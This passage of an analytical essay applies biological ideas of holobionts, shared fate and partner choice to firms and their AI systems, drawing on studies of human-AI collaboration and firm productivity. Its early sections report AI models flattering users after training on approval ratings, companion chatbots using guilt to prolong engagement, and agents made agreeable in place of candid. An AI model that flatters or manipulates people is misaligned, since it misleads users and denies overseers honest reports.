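An episode at OpenAI in the spring of 2025 illustrates the other half. The company released an update to its GPT-4o model, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users too heavily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Here people's approval did affect which model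 millions of them received. The withdrawal shows that a vendor can also act as the squid does and remove a version it judges harmful, but OpenAI did so only after the flattery had become conspicuous, and milder flattery might have stayed.

This closely resembles the second failure in Sharp and Foster's model. The vendor monitors approval because it usually accompanies useful answers. But a model can become less useful without losing approval, and selection by approval will not correct that.

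Some designs keep people engaged without pleasing them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. In experiments, replies that made people feel guilty or curious produced up to 14 times more activity after the goodbye, but the same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app. Whether such tactics spread therefore depends on what the vendor measures. A vendor that keeps whichever version produces the longest sessions will favour them, while one that chooses versions by how many subscribers remain after a year may not.

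Evidence on reliance is harder to interpret. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The experimenters randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so lonelier people may have used it more. Reliance also need not involve conflict. A driver who relies on a navigation system and arrives on time has lost nothing. There is a conflict only if people use some versions of an AI system more because those versions weaken their ability to manage without it.

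### Employees, firms and vendors

There are more conflicts inside a firm, because employees, managers, AI agents and vendors succeed by different standards. A dispatcher who records all her methods in the company's AI configuration makes the company easier to copy, but also makes herself easier to replace. If dispatchers who withhold some of their methods keep their jobs longer and train the newcomers, withholding will spread within the company, even though it makes the company less able to found other companies.

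An AI vendor can increase its revenue in ways that reduce its customers' profits. If customers pay by the amount of text, a model that writes longer answers brings in more revenue, so the vendor has a reason to keep it. A freight company using that model pays for the extra text and for the time its staff spend reading it. The vendor also sells to the freight company's rivals, so it may lose nothing if one of them drives the company out of business.

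The Price equation gives a rough idea of when competition among firms could correct such problems. Suppose half of all freight companies have instructions that make their AI agents report bad news promptly, and these companies start 10 per cent more new companies than the others do. Within each company, managers prefer agreeable agents and replace 1 per cent of the candid instructions with flattering ones every year. If companies reproduce every ten years, managers will have replaced about 9.6 per cent of the candid instructions by then. Candour can spread only if the loss per generation is below about 4.5 per cent, so it declines in the industry even though it helps every company that has it. Sales teams that split every year and had the same advantage per generation would lose only 1 per cent each time, so candour would spread among them. Short generations help teams for the same reason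 that van Vliet and Doebeli give for hosts.

A head office that closes its worst teams and copies its best could also deliberately select for candour, as the experimenters did for yellow. It would have to rank teams by something that flattery cannot improve, because ranking them by their managers' satisfaction would speed up the decline in candour.

### Shared fate and partner choice

Two main mechanisms limit conflict between biological partners. Under *shared fate*, neither partner can reproduce unless the other does, as with aphids and *Buchnera*. Under *partner choice*, one side can refuse or drop a partner that does not help, as the legume does when it starves a nodule. Foster and colleagues consider this kind of control the most important reason mammals' microbes are helpful.

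Partner choice and shared fate both reduce conflict, but they work against each other. Partner choice requires alternatives and the freedom to take them, while partners share a fate when they have no alternatives. An aphid has to keep the *Buchnera* it inherited, but a squid inherits none of its bacteria and can favour those that glow over those that don't.

A firm faces *lock-in* when leaving a supplier would cost so much that it stays even if the service is poor. Lock-in weakens the firm's threat to leave, even though it also ties the firm's fate to its AI system, which a biologist might at first see as the beginnings of a new individual. Suppose a new version of a vendor's model would raise the average customer's bill by 5 per cent without benefiting the customer. If a tenth of customers would leave, the vendor's revenue would fall by 5.5 per cent, so it has good reason to drop the plan.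 If only 2 per cent would leave because of lock-in, its revenue would rise by 2.9 per cent.

This lock-in is also one-sided. The freight company may fail without the model, but a vendor with 10,000 customers of equal size loses only 0.01 per cent of its revenue when the company fails. Shared fate would restrain the vendor only if the dependence were mutual, for example if the vendor took a share of the company's profits instead of a fee, or if the company built a model that nobody else used. A company that built its own model would be in the aphid's position if that model fell behind. Rainey's warning that people could end up like mitochondria rests on the same imbalance, since a part that cannot leave has little influence over the part that coordinates the whole.

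A firm that changes its AI system whenever a better one appears has little conflict with any of them. But frequent switching also makes the firm and its offspring less likely to keep the same partner, so the firm and any one of its AI systems are a poor candidate for a unit of selection.

A firm can avoid part of the dilemma by treating the configuration and the model differently. If the firm owns the configuration, meaning its instructions and records, and can move it between vendors, the configuration spreads only when the firm or its offspring do. This gives it something like the shared fate of *Buchnera*, while the model stays replaceable, like the squid's bacteria. The firm must still notice when a model serves it badly. A freight company can check its late deliveries and lost customers, which flattery doesn't change. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel has no such record, and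 participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the version that left them less willing to make peace.

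## Whether success depends on the pairing, and which partners count

For a firm and its AI system to be an interactor together, some of the pair's success must depend on which firm has which system. A firm could copy its system into every company it founds, with no conflict between firm and system, and the two might still not be a unit of selection. The firm might succeed because it is well run, and the system might spread because it is good, regardless of how they are paired.

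### Telling a pairing from two separate causes

Suppose freight companies X and Y each try AI models A and B. The numbers are loads delivered on time per week, in thousands:

| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company X | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Company Y | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Average | 10 | 8 | 9 |

X delivers 4,000 more loads than Y with either model, and A adds 2,000 loads in either company. The company and the model are therefore separate causes of success in this case. The overall average is 9,000 loads, and the 12,000 that X delivers with A is that average plus 2,000 for X and 1,000 for A.

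The numbers could also have come out like this:

| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company X | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Company Y | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Average | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Now the two models have the same average, and which is better depends on who uses it. X is 1,000 loads above the overall average and A adds nothing on average, so X with A should deliver 10,000 loads. It delivers 12,000, and the extra 2,000 come from the pairing. This is the epistasis that Lloyd and Wade look for between hosts and microbes.

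Whether a table shows a pairing effect can also depend on the scale of measurement. In the first table, A adds 2,000 loads in both companies, but that is 20 per cent more for X and 33 per cent more for Y. Selection works on ratios, so a test that counts offspring should compare percentages, and by that standard even the first table shows a slight pairing effect. The second table shows one on any scale, because A is better for X and B is better for Y.

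Such an effect matters for evolution only if the pairings persist or someone copies them. Suppose there are 25 companies of each kind in the second table, and each founds new companies in proportion to its output. X with A makes up 33.3 per cent of the new companies, compared with 27.8 per cent if pairing were random. As with hosts and microbes, this excess lasts only to the extent that new companies keep their parent's model. If each new company picks one of the two models at random, X still becomes more common, but only because it does better on average.

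To find out which table is right, someone has to swap the partners. If X always uses A and Y always uses B, ordinary business records won't include the other two outputs. In biology, removing a host's microbes shows whether it needs any, but testing whether it needs its own means replacing them with another host's. Haag describes a swap of this kind in stinkbugs. The result looks more like the first table, since the pest's bacteria helped both species hatch on the crop. Morris cites transplants in which animals did worse with another species' microbes, which looks more like the second table.

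### Experiments on people working with AI

Most experiments on people and AI resemble experiments that remove a host's microbes, because they compare people who have AI with people alone, and sometimes with AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

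Behind the average, the results depended on which partner was better alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 81 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 55 per cent and people with the AI 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

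Those systems were mostly older than today's chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. It covers 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better partner by 0.35, although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone. The combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the overall pattern has held despite a large change in technology.

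A shortfall of this kind doesn't rule out a pairing effect. Suppose two AI systems each score 80 alone. Ann scores 78 with the first and 70 with the second, and Ben does the reverse. Both do worse than an AI alone, but their scores still depend on which system they work with. However, a firm would have a good reason to take Ann and Ben off the task, which would end the pairing.

Some combinations beat both partners. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order. A standard algorithm advised a language model, which then advised the person. The person and the language model also each worked with the algorithm without the other, and the better of these two pairs scored 0.484. All three together scored 0.534, about 10 per cent higher.

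Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, tested whether AI adds to what a human colleague contributes. They assigned 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble to work on real product problems, either alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Judges who did not know who had used AI scored the proposals. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.245 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.373 higher and pairs with AI 0.392 higher. If the benefits of a colleague and of AI added up, pairs with AI would have scored 0.618 higher. The colleague and the AI may therefore have contributed some of the same things, although the estimates are imprecise enough that chance could explain the shortfall. If their contributions do overlap, a firm has less reason to keep both.

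A word-guessing game gave the opposite result in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026). Each game had ten rounds, and in each round one player made ten guesses at a hidden word. Guesses closer in meaning to the hidden word scored more points, and each player saw the best guess so far. Games that mixed people with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 87.76 points, compared with 65.25 for Gemini alone and 72.83 for a mixture of Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

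AI players tended to stay close to the hint they received, even a poor one, while people more often tried something unrelated. Gemini did much better in mixed games than on its own, but people scored about the same whether or not AI was playing. Games with only people caught up with mixed games by the ninth and tenth rounds, so much of the mixed games' advantage was in reaching the same level sooner. The AI players' success clearly depended on having people in the game. But a different person played each human round, and the experiment did not test whether certain people suited certain models.

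Success also depends on the task. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports that two people with one deliberately contrary AI teammate improved more than three people did on an analytical task. It found no such difference on creative or ethical tasks.

The closest experiment to a swap is in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025). They measured the personalities of 1,258 people and paired each with an AI agent instructed to have a randomly chosen personality. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank, and 1,168 other people rated the results. Extraverted people's advertisements were 0.39 standard deviations worse with a conscientious AI, and conscientious people's were 0.29 worse with an agreeable one. Instructing the AI to be conscientious lowered the quality of the text on average but raised it for conscientious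 people, a pattern similar to the one in the second table.

This is good evidence that success can depend on the pairing. It is also evidence about AI configurations, because every agent ran on the same model and only the instructions differed. Ju and Aral could not have predicted the best matches from whether the two personalities were similar or different. Selection could therefore play a role, because a firm that happened on a good match and kept it would have an advantage over rivals, who could not easily work out the match for themselves. But the people met their AI partners once, for less than an hour, and the model dates from 2024. In the chat records, the AI also seems to have pushed back slightly less in the three worst pairings, so part of the effect may be flattery.

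Pairs that stay together may come to depend on each other more. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the data from the 2024 review and suggests that human–AI combinations do better when people learn how their decisions turned out and see the AI's explanations. A dispatcher with two years of such feedback might know when to overrule a particular system. Much of that knowledge would be useless with another system, and a newcomer would lack it. A single laboratory session can't show how large this effect becomes.

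### Productivity, growth and new firms

AI affects selection among firms only if it changes which firms survive, grow and found others. It can improve firms' work without changing this. Suppose AI cuts every freight firm's costs by 10 per cent and competition lowers prices by the same amount. Every firm is then more productive, but none has gained on its rivals. A less profitable firm can also have higher fitness than a very profitable one, if it uses its earnings to found three new firms while the other pays all its profits to shareholders.

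So far, many firms have noticed little change even in productivity. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that about 70 per cent of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia have adopted AI. The underlying paper, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), reports that over 80 per cent of the firms surveyed saw no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. The firms expected AI to raise their productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of nearly 750 executives, reports productivity gains that differed between sectors. Both surveys could be right if a minority of firms accounts for most of the gain.

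Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that firms that use AI more widely tend to perform better. They also found that deploying AI in business functions is associated with falling employment, so the number of employees is a poor measure of a firm's success. Wider AI use may not cause the better performance, though, because good managers might both adopt AI widely and run a firm well. Douglas and Inkpen warn of the same problem with microbes. A richer diet can change an animal's microbes and also make it grow faster, so the microbes may be associated with growth without causing it.

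Random assignment avoids this problem. *Mapping AI into Production* describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, some of which received information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44 per cent more uses for AI than the others, which evidently needed more than access to it because they had yet to discover where in their own business it would help. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave AI assistance to Kenyan entrepreneurs and found that its effect varied between businesses.

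These experiments suggest that the value of AI varies with the firm. This is a weaker result than a pairing effect like the one in the second table, where one firm does best with A and another with B.

AI also seems to affect how many firms are founded. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found that industries more exposed to generative AI had 20 per cent more startup formation than less exposed ones, and that the new firms were smaller. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used company registrations in China up to the end of 2024 to compare small areas with more and less AI expertise. Those with more expertise had a surge in new firms after ChatGPT's release. Small firms accounted for all of the surge, and fewer large firms started up.

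However, a new firm is not necessarily the offspring of another firm. Someone who leaves a warehouse job and starts a delivery business with a chatbot's help has not inherited any company's AI configuration. These findings show that AI can make it easier to start a firm, but they don't show that successful combinations of firms and AI are leaving more descendants. They also don't show whether firms that use AI survive longer.

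In principle, researchers could randomly assign model A or B to several hundred freight companies and count the survivors and their offspring after ten years, but vendors would probably retire both models long before then. A company with 40 sales teams could run a more practical test by moving its AI configurations between teams every month. If each team sold most with its own configuration, the company would have found a pairing effect on sales, but not on offspring.

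### Where the unit ends

Even a successful swap would not show which partners belong to the unit. Douglas and Inkpen think this problem undermines the claim that holobionts are interactors. A honeybee's success depends on its gut bacteria, but also on the flowers it feeds from, and the flowers depend on the bee. If an interactor consists of everything that jointly produces success, they see no principled reason to include the bacteria and leave out the flowers. Taken to an extreme, this criterion would also include the plants that make the bee's oxygen. The usual definition of a holobiont leaves out the flowers but includes every neutral microbe in the bee, although those microbes have no effect on its success.

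Bordenstein and Theis treat a flower and its pollinator as two interacting holobionts. Douglas and Inkpen object that this asserts a boundary without justifying it. Saying that the microbes belong because they live in or on the host adds nothing to the phrase "host and microbes", and location is not always clear. Morris asks whether a microbe one centimetre from a plant's root differs in any important way from one a centimetre from the lining of an animal's gut. Some of the microbes on a whale's skin also spend part of their lives in open water.

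Some biologists therefore prefer the word "metaorganism", which covers only the host and the microbes that affect it. Which microbes count then depends on what one is studying. In the honeybee gut, one set of bacteria recycles waste nitrogen, and another set in a different part of the gut digests the walls of pollen grains. A researcher studying nitrogen would include different bacteria in the bee's metaorganism than one studying pollen. Douglas and Inkpen would rather name the trait and the organisms involved.

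They do not discuss AI, but their objection applies to it too. A freight company and its AI system can't deliver anything without the vendor's engineers and a data centre. Rival companies that rent the same model help to pay for its development, and their data may improve it. By contrast, the company's own AI configuration may contain dozens of old instructions that no longer have any effect. If the unit includes everything that contributes to the company's success, it extends to most of the economy and has no rivals left for selection to act on.

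Lloyd and Wade's two criteria suggest a better way than location to decide which partners count. A partner would count only if it tended to stay with the other partners as the composite grew or reproduced, and if replacing it changed the composite's success relative to its rivals in a way that depended on those partners. This rule excludes the flower, because a bee visits many flowers, each flower receives many bees, and no bee colony passes its flowers on to a daughter colony. It also excludes neutral microbes, because replacing them doesn't affect the composite's success. Gut bacteria that nestmates pass to one another could still count, with the colony as their host.

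The rule also addresses part of the problem about nitrogen and pollen. A colony's total number of daughter colonies does not depend on which trait a researcher studies, and both sets of bacteria can affect it. But effects on that total range from very large to almost nothing, and the rule sets no minimum size for an effect to count. The rule also excludes most of the microbes in most holobionts. The reply therefore shows that a unit containing a host and some of its microbes need not be arbitrary, but it is also largely a concession that the holobiont, as biologists usually define it, is not that unit.

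In the freight company's case, the rule excludes the data centre. A power cut there would stop every company that used it, and moving one company's software to another data centre would rarely change how that company compared with its rivals. The rule also excludes the rivals, which compete with the company and do not accompany it into new ports. It excludes most vendors because they serve the whole industry, but a team of engineers who built a model for one company and moved with the model into that company's offspring might qualify.

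It is harder to say whether the model is part of the unit. In the second table, X does better with A than with B, so replacing the model matters even if a thousand other companies also rent A. X's offspring might also keep renting A, but they would then inherit the choice of A, which is one line in the AI configuration, and not A itself. Similarly, a plant could inherit a trait that makes its seeds sprout only in salty soil. This would keep its descendants on the soil that suits them without making the soil part of the plant. Unlike soil, the model is changed by a vendor in response to customers, but hardly at all in response to X alone. The model therefore seems to belong to the environment and the configuration to the unit, as with the families whose devices all run one vendor's model.

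The rule applies just as strictly to people, because a new company has to hire its own. A dispatcher may work far better with the company's AI configuration than her colleagues do, so replacing her would matter. But the next company inherits only the instructions that suited her.
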